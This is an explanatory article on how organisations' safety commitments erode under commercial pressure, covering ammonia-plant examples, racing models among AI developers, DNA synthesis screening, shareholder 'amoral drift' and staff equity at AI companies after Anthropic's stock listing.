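# How safety commitments erode under commercial pressure, and the safeguards meant to hold them

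## What a safety commitment is and when a change counts as erosion

A safety commitment is a stated promise to take a protective measure, or to refrain from a risky act, even when that takes money or time. Airlines, hospitals, reactor operators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all make such promises, some because a regulator asks for them and some to win the trust of customers, staff or the public. Organisations sometimes loosen a promise because they have learned that the precaution was useless. A change counts as erosion when the precaution still works but has become inconvenient or expensive, and people lose protection so that the organisation can save money or effort. Accident investigators, lawyers and, more recently, AI researchers have studied how erosion happens and what might slow it.

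Definitions differ on how firm a statement must be to count as a commitment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, treats a commitment as a written statement, on the official record, of a specific action that the operator "has agreed or volunteered to take", according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI developers' safety policies, counts any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". This broader definition is useful in practice because it still covers a promise after its wording weakens from "must" to "may". Whatever the verb, a commitment means doing what was promised even when that costs money or takes extra time. A company that inspects its tanks only because inspection is profitable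 has only a habit, and outsiders learn whether it has a commitment when inspection is no longer profitable.

### Why commercial pressure works against safety

Commercial pressure is any push towards revenue, lower cost, speed or market share, whether from rivals, investors, staff or customers. In medicine and heavy industry the usual term is production pressure. PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, describes an anaesthetist who had to fill in for a sick colleague at the last minute. Rushed and stressed, he took the wrong vial from the refrigerator. Staff had to give the patient more sedation and breathing support for about half an hour before they could reverse the drug. Prielipp (2020), in *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals*, relates such pressure to safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's idea of a trade-off in which people gain efficiency by giving up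 thoroughness.

The conflict would be milder if safety paid off as promptly as it costs. A worked example in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how far apart the two can be. HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and its example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each death prevented at about £1.34 million in 2003 prices, with smaller sums for injuries, which puts the total harm at roughly £37.1 million. The value of removing the risk altogether, for the whole life of the plant, is then:

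£37.1 million × 0.00001 × 25 ≈ £9,300

HSE deliberately favours safety by multiplying the benefit, in this case by up to about 10, so the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. That is £310 for each monthly inspection over 25 years, and the figure would be that high only if the inspections removed the risk completely.

The £310 appears in this month's accounts. The benefit is avoiding an explosion, but on these figures about 3,999 in every 4,000 plants would run for 25 years without one even if they spent nothing. A manager who cancels the inspections will therefore almost certainly seem to have made the right decision. Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company, since HSE counts harm to neighbours and the wider community as well as to workers. The company's interests and the public's partly overlap. HSE notes that a major accident can damage a firm's reputation,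 share price and customer base, and that these concerns often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. But the firm suffers those losses only if an accident happens, which is rare and may be years away.

### Three ways a commitment weakens

Suppose a plant on the edge of a town stores ammonia under pressure, and its owner publishes a promise: "We will inspect every relief valve once a month." A relief valve lets gas out before a tank bursts. If it sticks shut, nobody may notice until the pressure rises.

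The owner can weaken this promise by **repeal**, which means changing the text. The crudest method is to delete the sentence, but changing "once a month" to "once a quarter", or "will inspect" to "may inspect", also repeals part of it. Zhu lists six features of a commitment that an edit can alter: its scope, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly it obliges them, what they must disclose and what follows from a result. Sometimes the wording is kept but moved to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations, which Zhu records separately as relocation. The plant's owner might move the sentence from the public policy to a maintenance handbook.

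**Reinterpretation** changes what people think a commitment means without changing its text. "Inspect" once meant that a technician took the valve off and tested it, and now it means a glance from the walkway. "Every relief valve" comes to mean every valve on a tank in use. Each reading is arguable, and small words can decide which one applies. Zhu had to adopt a rule that a list after "including" defines what a promise covers, while a list after "for example" only illustrates it. If a company has no such rules, the people who must keep the promise also decide what it means.

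In the remaining form, **starvation**, the commitment's text and meaning stay the same while the money, staff or time behind it shrinks. The plant cuts its inspection team from six technicians to two. The forms still come back signed each month, but each valve now gets four minutes. *Safety Culture Threat*, a guide from the Canada Energy Regulator, describes the symptoms: tasks without enough time or resources, deadlines based on optimistic assumptions, leaders who grow less strict about procedures when work falls behind, and rewards weighted towards output. The regulator warns of a gradual loss of safety margins. Starvation can also lead to repeal, since an owner whose two technicians cannot keep up with monthly inspections may present a quarterly schedule as simply realistic.

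Anyone with both versions of a document can detect repeal. Reinterpretation and starvation leave the text unchanged, so evidence of them has to come from budgets, staffing records or the people who do the work. Studies of published promises can therefore miss both improvements and declines in a company's practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, caution that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the reverse.

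### A working test

A weaker promise is thus not yet proof of erosion. A change counts as erosion when all three of these conditions hold:

1. Protection fell.
2. No new evidence about the hazard or the measure justified the fall.
3. The change relieved a commercial cost.

British safety law draws a similar line. Employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the test that regulators take from the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may refuse a precaution only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that a company may relax its controls in changed circumstances if the risk still meets that standard, but that the law rules out "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". An older HSE instruction, *HID's approach to ALARP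 decisions*, since withdrawn, called relaxation exceptional and gave two examples of a good reason for it, which were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought and a significant drop in the number of people at risk. HSE disregards a company's ability to afford a measure, and so does the Office for Nuclear Regulation in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

The test for erosion is stricter than the law on one point. An employer may lawfully drop a precaution when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But a higher price is not evidence about how dangerous the ammonia is or how well the inspections work, so a cut made because of price still counts as erosion. Some erosion is therefore lawful, and some may be sensible. The term describes how protection fell, and whether the company should have paid to keep it is a separate question.

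Four versions of the ammonia plant's story show how the conditions combine.

| What happens at the plant | Did protection fall? | Is there new evidence? | Did it relieve a commercial cost? | Is it erosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly automatic tests, at least as reliable, replace the monthly visits | No | Yes, about the measure | Yes | No |
| Trials show that valves take years to stick, and the owner moves to quarterly visits | Slightly | Yes, about the hazard | Yes | No |
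| A flood blocks the road and technicians miss two months | Yes | No | No | No, though it is a lapse |
| The plant loses a large customer and the owner moves to quarterly visits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Mixed cases are common. The trials might support a visit every two months while the owner moves to one every six. The evidence then justifies part of the change, and the rest is erosion. Or the owner may have paid for the trials only because the finance director wanted savings. That motive is a good reason to ask who designed the trials and whether anyone would have published an unwelcome result, but it does not make the findings false.

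Arguments about rivals are even harder to judge. The owner might say that a careless competitor will undercut any plant that pays for monthly inspections, take its customers, and leave the region no safer than before. This is a claim about what the measure achieves, so evidence for it would bear on the second condition. But any company under commercial pressure would like to believe it, so it needs support of its own, such as signs that customers would leave and that the competitor is more dangerous.

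Stelling and colleagues found that outside observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. A published reason at least gives observers something to check, even if it turns out to concern the company's costs rather than the hazard.

### Who holds power in a company

How long a promise lasts depends partly on who has the legal power to drop it. **Shareholders** own a company's shares, which give them a claim on its profits and usually a vote. In a typical corporation they elect the **board** of directors, which oversees the company and can dismiss its chief executive. Directors owe a **fiduciary duty**, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on behalf of others, here the company and its shareholders. Many directors believe this duty requires them to maximise the value of the shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*,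 a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts the view of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that this belief is mistaken but still steers boards towards profit.

A **corporate charter** is the company's founding legal document. It can set out the company's purpose and the voting rights of each class of share. Amending it usually takes a vote of the board and the shareholders, whereas managers can often rewrite an ordinary policy by themselves. Some founders go further and put the company under a **nonprofit parent**, an organisation that has no shareholders and controls the business, typically by choosing its directors. Others form a **public benefit corporation**, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, though the directors still decide how to weigh the two.

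OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and is a public benefit corporation, both gave their boards unusual freedom to put a mission ahead of profit. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is part of Google. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* (August 2026). Each company publishes a **safety framework**, a set of rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them. Stelling and colleagues, who counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, say these documents typically set risk thresholds, describe protective measures and name the people who decide.

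### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

A safeguard, in the sense that matters here, is any arrangement meant to keep a commitment in force when commercial pressure pushes against it. It may be a clause in a charter, an independent engineer, a trade body or a statute. Five questions help to judge how much weight it can bear:

1. Who can change the commitment?
2. Who sees the change?
3. Who can object?
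4. What does a breach cost?
5. Who can remove the guardian, meaning the person or body whose job is to enforce the commitment?

The NRC's system of voluntary commitments was weak on most of these questions when its inspector general examined it in 2011. A reactor's operator could change a commitment without the NRC's involvement, following guidance that the nuclear industry's policy organisation had written and the NRC had endorsed. No regulation required operators to report changes, and the NRC (2000) only encouraged them to evaluate changes and report them "when appropriate". NRC staff were supposed to audit a sample of each operator's commitments every three years, but the agency did not systematically track commitments. Staff who objected to a change could turn the commitment into a legal requirement, but only if they judged it essential for public health and safety. The NRC could respond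 to a breach with a Notice of Deviation, a request for a written explanation that is milder than the notice for breaking a rule. The agency said it had issued none for an unfulfilled commitment since 2007. The system looked stronger only on the last question, because an operator cannot dismiss the NRC employee who audits it, although the US president appoints the commissioners who head the agency.

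The NRC defends its use of commitments in *NRR Office Instruction LIC-105*, a guide for its staff. It argues that their advantages, including an easier flow of information with operators, usually outweigh the concern that operators are not legally required to keep them. That is reasonable if the most important promises become binding requirements. But this depends on staff knowing which promises should be binding, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that staff did not consistently understand what a commitment was or when to use one.

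## Competition from rivals who promise less

The ammonia plant's owner feared that a careless competitor would undercut any plant that paid for monthly inspections. Managers in many industries say the same, and sometimes they are right. A firm that keeps a costly commitment must charge more, release its product later or accept a lower profit. A rival without the commitment can cut its price or launch sooner, and customers who cannot see the difference in safety have little reason to stay with the careful firm. That firm then has less money for the same precautions next year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that an AI developer that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

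### A two-firm example

Two firms share a market worth 100, and both have promised to take a precaution that costs each of them 10. If both keep the promise, each sells 50, pays 10 and has 40 left. If only one firm drops the precaution, it sells 70 and its rival sells 30. Each firm that drops it, however, imposes an expected accident loss of 12 (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) on both firms, perhaps because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. A firm that drops the precaution alone therefore ends up with 70 − 12 = 58, and its rival with 30 − 10 − 12 = 8. If both drop it, each sells 50 and bears two accident losses, which leaves 50 − 24 = 26.

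| One firm's payoff | If the rival keeps the promise | If the rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the promise | 40 | 8 |
| It drops the promise | 58 | 26 |

Dropping the promise raises a firm's payoff by 18 whatever its rival does, from 40 to 58 if the rival keeps the promise and from 8 to 26 if the rival drops it. Both firms therefore drop it and end up with 26 each, though both would have preferred the 40 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither manager is reckless or doubts that the precaution works. The result is still erosion, because nobody has learned anything new about the hazard.

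A penalty can make keeping the promise more profitable than dropping it. If a firm is certain to pay 20 for dropping the promise, it earns 38 by dropping it and 40 by keeping it when the rival keeps its own, and 6 rather than 8 when the rival does not. Any certain penalty above 18 has this effect whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 72 to have the same effect on a firm that cares only about its average profit.

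A firm that drops the promise gains 18 because it saves 10 on the precaution and takes 20 from its rival, but loses 12 to accidents. Without the extra customers, it would be 2 worse off and would do better to keep the promise. But dropping the promise is profitable if the firm takes even slightly more than 2% of the market from its rival.

Firms that compete year after year have another reason to keep their promises. If the rival retaliates by dropping its promise too, the firm that dropped its promise first earns 26 a year instead of 40. Two years of that cost it 28, more than the 18 it gained. The threat of retaliation deters a firm only if each can see what the other does and expects to be in business long enough for the later losses to matter.

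### When one team takes the whole prize

Retaliation is no threat if the first firm to finish wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team does not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Capability largely decides the race when *µ* is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *µ* is low.

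Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won anyway one time in *n* and now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster when it does. Gain and cost balance when

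*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions.

More information makes things worse than this. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak, since it has little hope of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. For *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

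| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Public information can be safer than private information when both *µ* and enmity (*e*) are low. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it can lower it when *µ* is high and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and they are less likely to win against more rivals. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

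### What later models change

The finding about information has not held up as a general rule. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

The effect of information also depends on its subject: news about a rival's strength can make a close race more dangerous, while news about its restraint usually helps. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology whose failure would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. They may still race until disaster if they learn too slowly that a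 rival has stopped, or do not trust it to stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, presents a second model in which restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

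More recent work also supports the worry that having more competitors weakens safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gave an illustrative example in which three AI developers race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. These figures come from an assumed scenario, so they do not measure how dangerous AI is.

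Gan is more useful on causes. Developers race partly because each wants the prize and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, though it closes less if the other cause is removed first. The two-firm example gives a similar result. A firm would still gain 6 by dropping the promise if each had to compensate the other for the accident losses it caused, but it would not gain if market shares were fixed. Gan also found that when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. This gives some support to managers who say that slowing down alone achieves little, though in the model it does achieve something.

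How far this applies depends on how much a firm gains by finishing first. Writers for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argue that AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy advances, and that AI products have few of the network effects that lock customers in. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release products too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experience.

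Experimental evidence is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a game where "Unsafe" moves brought faster progress and more money but raised a player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more, though that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These patterns fit the theory, but the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed, and an Unsafe move put only the player who made it at risk.

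In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, with an estimated 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further measures.

### DNA made to order

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have faced a version of the two-firm problem for about twenty years. Laboratories order sequences online and the companies make them. When scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, they showed that such a service could also help someone make a weapon. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

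A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each one with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. In 2009 a group of suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which turned these checks into a common protocol. Members screen every gene order against a shared database, have an expert review any matches, verify the customer's identity, refuse orders they cannot clear and keep records for at least eight years. Membership is voluntary, so a company that doesn't want to pay for screening can stay out.

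Screening adds proportionally more to the cost of an order as DNA gets cheaper to make. Software can do the first comparison against known dangerous sequences, but a person has to investigate a match or a doubtful customer, and wages do not fall with the price of DNA. Suppose the checks cost an average of $5 an order. They add 5% to the cost of an order that takes $100 to make, but 25% if manufacturing falls to $20. A competitor that skips the checks can charge less for identical DNA.

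Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI notes that the US government acknowledges in its own policy that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe a goal of getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

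The White House issued the policy on November 5, 2026, to replace a 2024 framework that also applied only to federally funded research. By October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy any synthetic DNA, and any benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

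This resembles the penalty in the two-firm example, but it covers only part of the market. Privately funded buyers can still use any supplier, and a future administration can rewrite the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also fears that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy.

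Some suppliers want a law that binds everyone. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Firms that would rather earn 40 than 26 would ask for such a rule. Established companies may also welcome a rule that is harder for small newcomers to meet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, among the risks.

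Still, some suppliers have screened voluntarily for many years while rivals undercut them. A commitment can survive a competitive disadvantage, at least while the cost is small enough to absorb.

### The race to the top

In the two-firm example, customers move to the firm that drops its promise. Supporters of a "race to the top", a phrase Amodei often uses, think customers can also move toward the firm that keeps its promise. A bank or hospital that builds an AI model into its own service has good reason to pay more for one that will not embarrass it. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a careful developer, which matters when skilled people are scarce. When a leading firm takes a precaution and still sells a competitive product, rivals find it harder to refuse the same precaution, and regulators have a working example to copy. A careful firm that leaves the market gives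 up this influence, and less careful firms take its place.

Economic theory supports part of this case. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on one supplier's AI model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so safety lowers its costs and helps it compete. Competition generally leads such companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of making its model safer. The paper covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

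When Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. In the following days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic lost a powerful customer and gained many small ones, but the public was responding to a highly visible stand on weapons and surveillance. It is much less clear that people would switch apps over the quality of a developer's safety tests.

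DNA screening is better evidence that a few firms can raise standards for others. Suppliers showed over many years that screening was practical, and the government later made much the same checks a condition of funding. But only a rule with penalties extended those checks to firms that had not volunteered.

In the two-firm example, a reputation for safety only has to keep the careful firm from losing more than 2% of the market. It is most likely to do so when buyers can judge safety for themselves and would suffer the harm if it failed. A firm that hopes to lead by example also needs to be far enough ahead to absorb a delay, a condition Anthropic has written into its own safety framework. Competition is more likely to weaken a commitment when most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, when buyers cannot see the precaution, or when the harm falls on third parties, as it would if a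 customer used synthetic DNA to start an epidemic.

Customers of an AI developer soon notice if its chatbot is rude or gives wrong answers, but they cannot tell how carefully the company checked whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. Competition may therefore push the company to make its chatbot more reliable while cutting back on those checks.

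## Investors and staff who hold shares

Pressure to drop a safety commitment can also come from a company's owners, even when they care about safety. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) point out that shareholders are ordinary people with ethical concerns, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Yet Hart and Zingales expect listed companies to give little weight to the harm they do to others, a tendency they call **amoral drift**. They attribute this to how people behave when each of them has almost no influence on the result.

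### Why a shareholder who cares still sells

Suppose a company pays for a safety measure and its shares are worth 100 each. A bidder who cares only about money calculates that the shares would be worth 120 without the measure, and offers 110. One shareholder believes dropping the measure would do harm she values at 50 a share. If she owned the whole company, she would weigh a gain of 10 a share against harm of 50 and refuse.

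But suppose she owns only a small stake, and sees a 1% chance that her choice will decide whether the bid succeeds. In Hart and Zingales's model, people give weight to a harm only if they feel responsible for it, so she counts just 1% of the 50. She sells if

gain per share > chance of being decisive × harm per share

which here means 10 > 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. She would refuse only if she put her chance of being decisive above 20%, and few small shareholders in a large company could believe that. The others face the same sum, so the bid can succeed even if most of them hope it fails.

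The bidder can add a threat. He promises to pay 110 for every share offered to him, whether or not he wins control, and announces that if he wins he will force out the remaining shareholders at 102. A shareholder then does better to sell at 110 whatever they expect to happen, because they can buy back at 100 if the bid fails and would get only 102 by holding on if it succeeds.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals. On this view, a shareholder could take the extra money and spend it on preventing harm elsewhere. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable gifts, which a shareholder can make as easily as a company can. They reject it where profit and damage come from the same activity and nobody else can cheaply undo the damage. For example, a shareholder cannot use her dividend to reverse an explosion.

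### Why boards move first

The possibility of a takeover can lead directors to drop a safety measure even if nobody makes a bid. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 with the measure and 120 without it. A bidder could profit by buying the company and dropping the measure, and the directors know that a new owner would probably replace them. If they drop the measure themselves, the share price rises to 120 and the bidder can no longer make that profit. Directors who would prefer to keep the measure therefore have a reason to abandon it, and outsiders see only a routine saving.

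Nobody has a matching reason to restore the measure. An investor who bought the company at 120 to do so would end up with shares worth 100. Other people who care about safety would benefit without paying, so each would rather leave the purchase to someone else.

Hart and Zingales think takeovers are less of a threat than they once were. Hostile bids are rare, and Delaware court decisions have made it hard to offer late sellers a much lower price. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that in effect makes a bidder win a shareholder vote first. A shareholder weighs the decision differently in a vote, because her vote matters only if it settles the result. She therefore votes as if it will, counts the full harm of 50, and votes to keep the measure.

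In their view the drift continues mainly because directors misunderstand their fiduciary duty, and many fund managers share the mistake. Fund managers now cast most of the votes. Households owned 80% of listed American shares when Friedman wrote, but by 2017 they owned 27% and institutions held 60%. A pension fund may vote for the riskier, more profitable policy even if most of its members would have voted against it.

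The theory is weaker if people feel responsible even when they are not decisive. Hart and Zingales concede that a shareholder who acts only as she would want everyone to act would refuse the 110. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they note that some shareholders now press companies to take environmental and social measures that may lower their market value. Organised shareholders can therefore resist the tendency to drift, at least on issues that reach a vote.

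### Staff and suppliers with a stake

Hart and Zingales mention in a footnote that a founder who wants a company to pursue profit can load it with debt or tie managers' pay closely to profit. AI companies have extended this link between pay and profit to much of their staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term **superstakeholders** for employees, suppliers and others who are not ordinary shareholders but have a large stake in the company's future profits. It argues that they, more than outside investors, may pull AI companies away from their missions.

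A young company has little cash and banks hesitate to lend to it, so it pays scarce engineers partly in shares. Those shares give engineers more reason to favor risky strategies. An engineer who earns only a salary gains little from a risky strategy and may lose her job if it fails. If she also owns shares, success could make her rich, and failure would hurt her less than it would hurt most workers because other AI companies are eager to hire her.

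Superstakeholders also have more leverage than most investors. A company carries on when an unhappy shareholder sells to someone else, but it may not survive if its engineers resign together or its computing supplier cuts it off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. The chapter interprets OpenAI's 2023 board crisis as a victory for superstakeholders, but labels this interpretation speculative.

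### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Its staff held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price of $83, these were worth roughly:

(1.8 billion × $80.09) + (1.1 billion × $83) ≈ $235 billion

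The company had around 5,300 employees. If they held all of this, a 10% fall from the offer price would have cost them an average of about $4.5 million each. That is more than five years' base salary at the top of the $350,000 to $850,000 range Anthropic was advertising for staff software engineers. Most people had less at risk than the average, because early employees held so much. Cameron reports one estimate that 600 of them had more than $100 million each.

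Anthropic's managers seem to have seen the danger. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate wrote online that they had honestly answered "no" when asked if they would be happy with that. The question may put off people who mainly want money, but most candidates can guess the answer the company wants. Their answers also cannot show how they will feel once they own the shares.

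Some people who worried about safety have left Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

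This fits the superstakeholder theory only loosely. Coxon's resignation and the interviews show disagreement about safety, but not employees pressing managers to drop a precaution in order to protect the share price. Such pressure would be hard to see from outside, since an employee can just not raise an objection. Rapid hiring could also dilute a safety culture even if nobody owned shares. And wealth can make dissent easier, because someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign and has less to lose than someone still waiting for an award.

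Some employees plan to give their shares away, and ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes hopes that the listing will send billions of dollars to charity. These employees still have a reason to want a high share price, because a lower one means less for the causes they support.

Suppliers of computing power have a large stake too. Amazon and Google were among the investors who gained most from the listing, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Google, Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026). A company that sells computing power to Anthropic and owns its shares gains as both seller and shareholder when Anthropic trains and sells more models.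 Anthropic's charter lets a trust choose most of the board, which limits investors' votes but does not reduce Anthropic's dependence on these suppliers.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that an AI company could promise employees more shares after three years if it met its safety goals and fewer if it did not. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever judged the results would have great influence over pay, and a board that had itself drifted from the mission could set easy goals. Some dangers would also take much longer than three years to appear. Alternatively, the company could pay staff in cash raised through low-interest debt. The debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Few investors may be willing to lend on those terms.

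### Moody's before and after its listing

Anthropic has been a listed company for only a few weeks, but economists have studied how a listing can affect standards over a longer period at Moody's, an agency that rates how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Borrowers pay for the ratings and prefer high ones, while investors bear the loss if a rating is too generous. Moody's was part of Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate listed company.

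*Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013) compares Moody's ratings with those that its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the same corporate bonds. S&P was a useful comparison because it remained a division of another company throughout, while a change in economic conditions should have affected both agencies. Moody's rated 5,722 new bonds from 1995 to 1999 an average of 0.302 notches lower than S&P did, a notch being one step on the rating scale. It rated 2,783 new bonds from 2001 to 2005 an average of 0.286 notches higher. The researchers found no change in S&P's standards, so the swing of 0.588 notches came from Moody's.

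Moody's ratings rose most for the clients most important to its revenue, such as large and frequent bond issuers. Kedia and colleagues found little evidence that Moody's had become better at judging risk, as measured by how accurately its higher ratings predicted defaults. The rise therefore looks like the erosion of a safeguard, although a financial one. In related work, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's rated companies more generously when its own large shareholders had bigger and longer-held stakes in them.

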